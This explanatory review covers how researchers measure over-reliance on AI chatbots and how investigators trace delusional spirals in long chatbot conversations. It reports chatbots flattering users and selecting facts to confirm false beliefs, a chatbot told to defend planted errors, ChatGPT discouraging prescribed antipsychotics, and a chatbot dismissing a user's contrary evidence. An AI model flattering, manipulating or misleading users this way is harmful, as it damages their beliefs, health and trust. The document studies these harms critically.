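In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual definition also leads to contradictory diagnoses. In the example above, the user's first answers were right on 40 of the 100 questions and the chatbot's on 60. After seeing the chatbot's answers, the user got 56 right. Always following the chatbot would have worked better, so the user seems to have relied on it too little. But 32 of the user's 44 final mistakes came from adopting the chatbot's wrong answers, which looks like relying on it too much.

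### Separating how often from when

To judge whether a user relied too much on the AI's answer, Guo and colleagues compare the user with an imaginary rational one. The rational user sees the question, their own first answer and the AI's answer. They know how often they and the AI are each right in similar cases, but not which answer is right this time, and they choose the one with the better expected outcome.

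Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A person over-relies if this level is higher than the rational user's and under-relies if it is lower. A person can therefore follow a wrong answer without over-relying.

To apply this to the 100 disagreements, suppose they are of two kinds. In 60 of them, perhaps questions about common medicines, the chatbot is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, perhaps about rules that changed recently, it is right only 30% of the time. The user follows the chatbot in 80% of cases of both kinds. Four scores describe how well one can do:

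| Score | How to get it | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Use one source throughout, here the chatbot: (60 × .8 + 40 × .3) / 100 | .60 |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the chatbot in the 60 cases and oneself in the 40: (60 × .8 + 40 × .7) / 100 | .76 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Follow the chatbot 80 times, but in the best places, which are all of the 60 and 20 of the 40: (60 × .8 + 20 × .3 + 20 × .7) / 100 | .68 |
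| The user's actual score | Follow the chatbot in 80% of each kind | .56 |

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, .16, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources well. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / .16 = (.76 − .68) / .16 = .50

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / .16 = (.68 − .56) / .16 = .75

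The reliance loss comes from following the chatbot too often. The user followed it 80% of the time, while the rational user would have followed it 60% of the time. The discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1, so the user did worse than someone who followed the chatbot every time.

Correcting only how often the user followed the chatbot would not have helped. If the user had followed it in 60% of each kind of case, the reliance level would have been ideal and the reliance loss zero, but the score would have fallen to .52 and the discrimination loss would have risen to 1.5. This user needs to learn which questions the chatbot handles badly, and a general warning to trust it less could do harm.

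The example also illustrates the hindsight objection. Even the rational user adopts 12 of the chatbot's 40 wrong answers, because those 12 answer questions from the group it usually gets right. That is 30% over-reliance by the usual measure.

Because the framework works with payoffs, it can give more weight to a wrong dose than to a wrong launch date. It also ignores differences in reliance that don't affect the payoff. If the user and the chatbot were both guessing, every reliance level from 0 to 100% would produce the same result, so none would deserve criticism.

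### What changed when Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Only some participants saw explanations of the AI's answers. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy. People who saw explanations did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much.

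Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than a rational user would have. This lowered their scores very little, because the mis-reliant benchmark (the best score possible at their rate of following the AI) was close to the rational benchmark in every version of the experiment. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Participants beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. On this evidence, explanations should help people recognise which answers are likely to be wrong, and changing how much they trust the AI overall would achieve little.

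The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain because a researcher has to estimate what a rational user would have known. This is hard with long texts, where almost every question is unique. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the outcomes in the data as if the rational user could have learned them from the question. This sets the benchmark too high because it gives the rational user some hindsight. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which sets the benchmark too low, and report that their conclusions held.

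They also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw both together, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer therefore changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In almost all real chats, users don't have to give their own answer first, so they may rely on the AI differently from the participants in most of these experiments.

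### Doubting, checking and relying

Marta's chatbot is what Blanchard and colleagues call an organization-backed AI advisor, a system whose answers users can reasonably take as coming from a company or public body. When such a system hallucinates, Blanchard and colleagues consider separately whether the user doubts the answer, checks it, and acts on it. Checking can fail, for example when the user looks in the wrong place or overlooks the error.

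One of these steps can happen without the others. A user may doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it on a hunch. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examine reliance, but only six examine checking and two examine doubt. Researchers often infer doubt and checking from the user's final decision. Direct studies of customers using a real organisation's chatbot are rare, so it is not known whether seeing a pharmacy's name on the screen makes people check answers less.

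The most detailed evidence about checking comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

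| Questions for which a participant opened a page other than an AI tool | Participants |
|---|---|
| All six | 82 |
| Some | 54 |
| None | 63 |

Most people had a fixed habit of checking or not checking, and whether the chatbot was right on a particular question had no detectable effect on what they did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is not really an independent check. They also gave more correct answers when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong. One participant, who used ChatGPT all day, wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it".

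Opening more websites didn't make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think many stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. The researchers had also picked questions on which web sources conflict, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, whereas Marta's leaflet would have settled her question.

People who consulted other AI tools gave more correct answers, and Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting them as a way of checking. But each person did no better on questions where they used more AI tools than they usually did. The higher accuracy may be due to the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion.

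The study also tested a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters particularly when the chatbot is wrong. But the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

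The study didn't ask participants for their own answers before showing them the chatbot's, so it can't show how many would have chosen the wrong option anyway. It also describes people who checked every answer as under-relying, though checking everything seems sensible with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

### Signs of over-reliance in what users do

Users' behaviour might show, before any harm occurs, whether they are checking a chatbot's answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The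 researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and had instructed it to defend them if a participant challenged them.

For the summary and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that survived in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, it was the difference between how well people did with and without the chatbot. A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low scores.

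| Behaviour | Higher over-reliance | Lower over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, in the trip planning | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting, in the summary and the trip planning | No distinctive pattern | Reading the task carefully first |
| Consulting the chatbot, in the ranking | Going back to it for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
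| Editing, in the summary | Quick scrolling, then pasting a long passage | Small changes at particular points |
| Hesitating, in the ranking | A long pause, then follow-up questions to the chatbot | No distinctive pattern |

A sceptical question in a transcript is good evidence that the user doubted the answer, but it isn't evidence that they checked anything outside the conversation. Nine users in this experiment paused, apparently in doubt, and asked the chatbot questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They still tended to accept its answers, and one wrote that it "convinced me". The questions also gave the chatbot an opportunity to correct itself, but it had instructions not to.

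Liu and colleagues don't claim that these signs can identify an over-reliant individual, and they consider their data insufficient for a predictive model. Time pressure, low motivation and lack of expertise can all produce the same behaviour, and copying a whole paragraph is reasonable if the user has already checked it. Investigators also rarely have a record of mouse movements. Message times are easier to get and can show, for example, that a user sent off a contract 40 seconds after receiving ten pages of it.

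### Experts who had something to lose

The participants in these experiments had little at stake, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied more skilled and motivated people in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. For one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer that counted.

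Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams with AI did better than either the humans or the AI alone. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a right suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7% of cases. Subject experts who have to commit to an answer first and lose points for mistakes can evidently judge quite well when to rely on AI. The result is little evidence of how well a customer with a question about tablets would do, since the customer has none of these advantages.

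Even these players had trouble when one AI teammate repeated their team's wrong answer, and under-reliance rose to 64.5% in those cases. The confidence scores were little help in settling disagreements, since choosing the side with the higher score worked hardly better than chance.

The tournaments also included questions that an AI teammate could answer on its own, with points lost for a mistake. Teams could mute the AI beforehand if they didn't trust it. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and together the teams achieved 79% of the gain available from perfect timing. Gor and colleagues found that 73% of mutings came too late and 18% too early, and they interpret the late ones as over-reliance. However, they judged timing against a strategy that required knowing in advance which questions the AI would get wrong. A team that waited for two or three bad answers before muting a new teammate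 may have been acting reasonably on what it knew.

### Questions without a right answer

All these measures assume that someone can tell which answer was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied the idea of well-calibrated trust far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That is true, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head.

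By the usual measures, the hiker relied on the tool appropriately, because it was reliable and its answer was correct. But the length of the path was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about, because the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol say that trust calibration reduces such a decision to whether to accept the recommendation, which hides the choice of what to decide and how to decide it. They add that a conversation can change a user's beliefs and goals, and therefore the standard for judging the advice.

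They address Guo and colleagues directly, and write that the framework works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". That seems correct, but how much it matters depends on the case. How long to wait between two tablets is a settled problem with an answer on the leaflet. Whether to leave a marriage or give up a job isn't, and an investigator can't calculate an over-reliance rate for someone who did either after weeks of talking to a chatbot. In those cases, the investigator would do better to ask whether the conversation led the user to stop considering other options and whether the user's aims changed during it.

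Benk and Sokol also distinguish deciding what to do from deciding how to decide, which people often do in advance. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation. This distinction helps with ordinary cases like Marta's. She probably never considered whether this particular answer about the drug was right. She had decided to ask the chatbot instead of reading the leaflet, and that is the decision we can call reasonable or unreasonable.

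### What the measures can say about one user

Estimating a user's over-reliance rate takes many decisions, but an investigation usually concerns one. For a single wrong answer, the rate can only be 0% or 100%. Even if a user had disagreed with the chatbot ten times when it was wrong, and had followed it eight of those times, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%. Marta had no answer of her own before she saw the chatbot's, so Guo and colleagues' reliance level is undefined for her.

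Their central idea still applies, which is to compare what the user did with what a sensible person would have done with the same information. In most real cases the alternative to following the chatbot isn't to follow one's own first answer but to check, an option that their two-way choice leaves out. Checking is worth the effort if:

probability that the answer is wrong × harm that the check would prevent > cost of checking

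Marta could have checked the leaflet in ten seconds. If the worst she could have expected from a wrong interval was a drowsy day, which she would have valued at eight lost hours (28,800 seconds), checking was worthwhile unless she had reason to believe that the chatbot made such errors less than once in 2,880 answers. She had no such reason. By this standard she relied on the chatbot too much, and this would be true even if its answer had been correct.

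If she had thrown the leaflet away and would have needed 20 minutes to reach a pharmacist, the threshold would have been 1 in 24. Following a pharmacy's own chatbot would then have been much easier to defend. The numbers are rough, but to estimate them, the investigator has to state what the user stood to lose and how easily they could have checked the answer. The time that checking takes also makes a general duty to check everything unrealistic. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which almost nine in ten utterances in information-seeking tasks contained a claim worth checking.

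The calculation assumes that the user knew an error was possible and where to look. An investigator should establish which warning signs this user could have noticed, such as an earlier mistake in the same chat, a conflict with something the user already knew or a source that didn't support the claim. This depends partly on expertise, since a nurse might have found eight hours odd for a drug of this type. If there was no sign and no convenient way to check, calling the user over-reliant adds nothing to the finding that the answer was wrong.

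Group studies can at least show what behaviour is normal. Nearly a third of participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues never opened an outside page other than an AI tool, although they had a search button in front of them. Marta's failure to check was therefore quite ordinary. A company offering such a chatbot should expect this behaviour, even though being ordinary doesn't make it reasonable.

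Only the second tablet was a case of reliance. Marta's drive to the station should count as a misreading, because she missed the warning and never weighed it. A study that compared the drive with the chatbot's advice would wrongly record under-reliance, since she didn't follow a correct answer.

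## Tracing how a false belief grew over a long conversation

Unlike Marta, who followed one answer for one afternoon, some users talk to a chatbot for months and grow more and more certain of something false, and no single answer explains why. Researchers call this a delusional spiral. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), a clinical viewpoint, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and notes that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. An investigator therefore has to trace the history of the belief, including who first put it into words and what made the user more certain of it.

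### Three accounts of where the belief comes from

One possibility is that the user brings the delusion and the chatbot merely echoes it. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that "AI psychosis", the popular name for chatbot-linked delusions, is a familiar illness in a new form. People with psychosis have long built the media of their time into their delusions, believing, for example, that the radio or television was sending them messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026) lists newer versions, such as hacked phones, brain implants and a life secretly filmed as a reality show. Radio and television shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Someone who now believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission might have believed the same of a newsreader fifty years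 ago. Carlbring and Andersson concede that a chatbot, unlike a book or film, can converse with the user and agree with the delusion.

On a second account, the chatbot instils the belief in someone who was well. The evidence for this comes largely from press reports. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, retell the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The chatbot advised him to take more ketamine and cut off contact with his relatives, and he did both. But he must already have been taking ketamine, which shows how hard it is to be sure that someone was well beforehand. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, warn that press reports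 may miss sleep loss, drug use, recent trauma or mild earlier symptoms that a careful clinical history would reveal.

In the third account, the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) names this pattern after a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user restates it more firmly, adding to the text that the chatbot responds to. The researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The simulation involved no people, so it shows only how the model adapts to paranoid text, and the researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

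### What clinical cases can establish

Pierre and colleagues had access to both a patient and her chat logs. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

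The idea came from her, and the chatbot made it seem achievable. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped to form the delusion in a way that a television set could not have. Three months later, after she had lost more sleep, the delusion returned largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which was then running GPT-5. Pierre and colleagues take this as some support for the view that the chatbot was more coincidental than causal. But the relapse is weak evidence about the first episode because she had already formed the belief once.

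In other cases the order of events is clearer. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already on medication for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot can't have caused the onset, although it may have hindered his recovery. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who asked a chatbot about past lives and ancestral practices, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The chatbot seems to have supplied part of the delusion, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so physical illness may explain much of her condition.

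A chatbot can contribute to a harmful decision even if it didn't cause the user's illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". Shah and Morrin judge the drugs the likelier cause of his mania and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. But ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication. The evidence that ChatGPT influenced his refusal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made him ill.

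The largest clinical study so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, according to their notes.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
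| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, a larger share than among patients with harmless chatbot use. The raters classed only three as previously healthy people whose symptoms the chatbot had set off, so the larger share does not by itself show that chatbots instil delusions. Bergson and colleagues suggest that the early phase of a psychotic illness makes people particularly vulnerable.

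The absence of coauthors is weak evidence against mutual reinforcement, because the raters read clinicians' notes, not chat logs. A note that "ChatGPT agreed with him" would look like amplification even if he and ChatGPT had built the story together over 500 messages. The study also can't test whether chatbots worsen psychosis, since the researchers selected the 28 patients because their notes recorded such worsening.

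Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, describe chatbots as "contextual modifiers" that may act on an existing vulnerability, but make no causal claim. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that the case evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis. That conclusion seems too broad for single cases if it covers every kind of influence. The cases can't show what would have happened without a chatbot, but some show who introduced an idea and which advice a patient followed.

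### How true facts can mislead a perfectly rational user

It is tempting to assume that anyone who ends up with an outlandish belief must have reasoned badly. Chandra and colleagues test this assumption with a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly. Suppose that, after her accident, Marta begins to wonder whether the tablets have damaged her memory. They haven't, and she starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of her conversation with a chatbot has four steps:

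1. Marta voices an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure of damage, she says "I think they've harmed me" 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two new facts, such as a study or a patient's report.
3. It mentions one of them.
4. Marta updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and the next round begins.

Facts can point either way. If the tablets did damage memory, each fact would have a 3/5 chance of pointing to damage. Since they don't, the chance is 2/5. A fact that points to damage therefore changes Marta's odds as follows:

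new odds = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A reassuring fact divides the odds by 1.5. Starting from even odds, Marta needs twelve more facts suggesting damage than reassuring ones to pass 99% certainty. Since 1.5^12 is about 130, her odds would then be about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Eleven would leave her at 98.9%. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a user becoming 99% certain of the false view within 100 rounds.

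An impartial chatbot mentions one of the two facts at random, so only 40% of what Marta hears points to damage, and she will almost always arrive at the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and it may make something up. Chandra and colleagues also model a sycophantic chatbot that never lies and can only choose between the two real facts. When Marta says that the tablets have harmed her, this chatbot can support her unless both facts are reassuring:

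chance of a true fact that supports the false view = 1 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 64%

So 64% of the replies to her worry support it, although only 40% of the facts do. When she voices the opposite opinion, the chatbot picks a reassuring fact if it can, and only 16% of its replies point to damage. If she is undecided, the two rates average 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot. But once she is 90% sure of damage, she mostly voices that view, and 59% of the facts she hears support it. Above about 71% certainty, which she passes after hearing three more facts for damage than against, most of the facts she hears support damage. The conversation then tends to push her further from the truth, even though the chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything.

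With these settings, an impartial chatbot would bring fewer than 1 in 100 such users to 99% certainty of the false view. A truthful chatbot that always flatters would do so to about 15 in 100. If the chatbot always flatters and can also lie, half of all users end up deluded, because the outcome depends on which opinion they happen to voice first.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from never flattering to always flattering. Truthful chatbots caused fewer spirals than lying ones, but a truthful chatbot that flattered in just 10% of its replies still caused significantly more than an impartial one. They cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for leading models at the time. A chatbot that made up facts at random also caused some spirals, but fewer than a lying chatbot that flattered, because random errors don't follow the user's opinion.

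They then gave the user a warning. The warned user knows that the chatbot may flatter and works out how much it does so while also learning about the tablets. Spirals became much rarer, but they didn't disappear:

| Chatbot | Levels of flattery that caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot, with a warned user |
|---|---|
| May lie | 10% to 50% of replies |
| Never lies | 20% of replies and above |

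Warned users notice when a chatbot constantly lies and flatters, and they stop listening to it. Flattery is harder to recognise when it consists of selected truths, so truthful sycophantic chatbots misled warned users more often than lying ones did. A chatbot can therefore be partly responsible for a false belief even if every claim it made passes a fact-check.

### What ideal reasoners show about real people

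The users who spiralled most often in this model reasoned perfectly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was impartial. Warned users had the right assumptions, so probability theory limits how often they can be badly misled. A rational person who starts at even odds and understands how the evidence was selected can reach 99% certainty of something false at most about once in 99 times, averaged over the levels of flattery they considered possible. The warning therefore works very well in the model. Chandra and colleagues rightly stress that even a small increase matters with a billion users, but that doesn't make a spiral likely for any one warned user.

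Real people may do worse. Chandra and colleagues report that Torres continued to spiral even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. They also cite experiments in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical while others welcomed it.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot: if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, humans should be too. But people can also be safer than this user, who has no other source of information and never closes the chat. Someone who gives little weight to anything a chatbot says would hardly be affected. People also rarely start undecided about outlandish ideas. Someone who initially gives a belief a 1 in 1,000 chance would need 29 net confirmations to reach 99%, instead of the twelve an undecided user needs, and would seldom voice the belief in the first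 place. The model does prove that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, so an investigator can't infer that a user was careless because they ended up deluded.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. They first proved that examples chosen to fit a user's hypothesis make the user more confident without bringing users as a group closer to the truth. The examples are what the user would expect to see if the hypothesis were right, so they contain no new information about whether it is.

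In the experiment, participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then showed them two more sequences, one at a time. For someone who guessed "increases by two", 8-10-12 would confirm the guess and 2-8-14 would refute it, although both follow the true rule.

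| How the chatbot chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To refute the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. However, more of them dropped out before the final confidence rating, so the comparison of confidence is less secure. The experiment is good evidence that selected true examples can mislead real people. But a five-point gain in confidence during a five-minute number puzzle is very far from a delusion, and Batista and Griffiths say it is not yet known whether the same mechanism affects deeply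 held beliefs.

### Measuring influence in the logs of 19 users

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for mutual reinforcement between users and chatbots in the logs of the 19 people whose messages Moore and colleagues had coded. An LLM judge had labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers examined how well earlier labels predicted later ones along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the chatbot to its own later messages, and from the user to their own later messages.

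In their model, each delusional message adds to a store of influence along two pathways, one to each side. The store shrinks every time the side it acts on writes a message. For a user's message, the prediction is:

log-odds of a delusion = user's baseline + 1.25 × stored influence from the chatbot + 1.01 × stored influence from the user

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. The equation for the chatbot's messages has the same form. A large coefficient means a strong influence, and a long half-life means the influence fades slowly. The table also shows the implied effect of a single delusional message on the odds of a delusion in the next message and in the third message after it.

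| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life (messages by the affected side) | Odds in next message | Odds in third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |

A delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion by 3.5. The coefficient of 5.68 would on its own imply a factor of almost 300, but in the model, that influence fades once before it first takes effect. For a typical participant with no earlier delusional messages in the conversation, the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion rises from about 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance of a delusional message from the user from about 5% to 8%. The user's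 influence on the chatbot is stronger at first, but by the third message the chatbot's influence on the user is slightly greater.

The strongest pathway over whole conversations was the chatbot's influence on itself. At an average moment, this added 1.09 to the log-odds of a delusion, compared with 0.39 for the user's influence on themselves, 0.38 from chatbot to user and 0.24 from user to chatbot. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its influence on itself raised the odds more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user has pushed it. The comparison is plausible because a chatbot receives its own earlier messages as part of the text it continues. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

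To test whether the user alone drives the delusion, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and refitted the model. The fit became clearly worse, with the usual measure of the difference at 2,988, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This is overwhelming evidence of a statistical link, but not of a large effect, because even a small effect can produce a large value across more than 180,000 user messages. On average, the full model gave each message's actual label only about 0.8% more probability than the reduced model did. The result counts against the view that the chatbot only echoes the user, but the researchers report no version without the pathway from user to chatbot, so they leave untested the view that the chatbot instils the delusion by itself.

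### Why prediction isn't proof of cause

If the user's next message can be predicted better from both sides' past messages than from the user's alone, statisticians say that the chatbot's messages "Granger-cause" the user's, a term named after the economist Clive Granger. Despite the name, this doesn't prove that one causes the other. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms because both respond to air pressure, but breaking the barometer won't prevent a storm.

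Suppose a user is becoming manic and sends excited but still ambiguous messages. The chatbot turns them into an explicit claim that the user has a cosmic mission, and the user makes the same claim an hour later. The chatbot's message predicted the user's, but the growing mania might have led the user to make the claim anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved causes like this could explain part of their result. They ruled out an experiment that would vary a chatbot's behaviour to see who becomes delusional, because it would be unethical.

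The topic of a conversation is another shared cause of delusional messages from both sides, since a chat about machine consciousness will contain more of them than a chat about dinner. The model has a baseline for each participant but not for each conversation, so it may count the effect of a persistent topic as persistent influence. This could inflate the estimates for all four pathways, particularly the chatbot's apparent influence on itself.

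The model can also miss real influence. It resets every store to zero when a new conversation begins, but people carry beliefs from one chat to the next. One user in the logs that Moore and colleagues describe asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations. The model counts that pasted message as part of the user's contribution, even though the chatbot wrote it.

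The logs also come only from people who had severe delusional episodes, so the chatbot's influence on an average user may be much weaker. Of the eleven participants whose main model is known, ten used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5, so the estimates may not apply to current chatbots. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant more often challenged delusional premises.

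Errors in the labels are a subtler problem. When the judge labelled a message as delusional, people agreed with it about two thirds of the time for users' messages and three quarters of the time for the chatbot's. The model treats every label as correct. Random errors would mostly make influence look weaker than it was. But the judge read each message along with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have led it to label the user's next message, perhaps just "yes, exactly", as delusional too. That label is sometimes right, but when it is wrong, it makes the chatbot appear to have influenced the user, which is the effect the researchers are looking for.

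Even a correct label describes only what someone wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Mehta and colleagues' results fit mutual reinforcement better than a chatbot that only echoes the user, and both sides probably contributed in their sample. The results can't show that a particular user would have stayed well with a different chatbot.

### Following the belief through one log

For a single case, an investigator learns more from reading the log in order than from fitting a model to it. The investigator can begin by writing the final belief in one sentence and splitting it into parts, then trace each part through the log. For example, "The tablets have damaged my memory, and the manufacturer is hiding it" has two parts, which may have different origins.

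| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who introduced it? | The earliest version in the chat, and in any diary or message to a friend from before |
| Who developed it? | Messages that add a name, a cause, an enemy or a special role for the user |
| What made the user surer? | Changes from "could it be" to "I know", and what the chatbot wrote just before |
| What did the chatbot leave out? | Facts against the belief that it had or could have found at the time |
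| What happened to doubts? | The chatbot's replies when the user hesitated or presented contrary evidence |
| What else was going on? | Lost sleep, drugs, changes in medication, bereavement, arguments |

An idea may appear in a conversation before the user believes it. Mehta and colleagues note that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually became sincere. An investigator should look for when the user began to treat the story as real, for example by making plans around it or telling relatives about it. The chatbot's part also depends on whether it responded to the change or continued in the same style.

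The row about omitted facts covers the kind of harm that Chandra and colleagues modeled. If the chatbot described nine real patients with memory trouble but never mentioned a large trial that found no memory trouble, each description could be accurate and the overall picture false. To show this, the investigator needs the evidence available on those dates. If the company kept the search results the chatbot received, they may also show which facts it had but didn't mention.

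The user's doubts are especially informative because they show what the chatbot did when it had a chance to correct the belief. In one of the logs, the user presented articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's supposed sentience. The chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. By then the chatbot was arguing for the idea against the user's own attempt to check it, regardless of who had first raised it. In other cases, the chatbot gives good advice. It gave Shah and Morrin's patient some sensible advice, including to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, and a fair account of that conversation has to include this.

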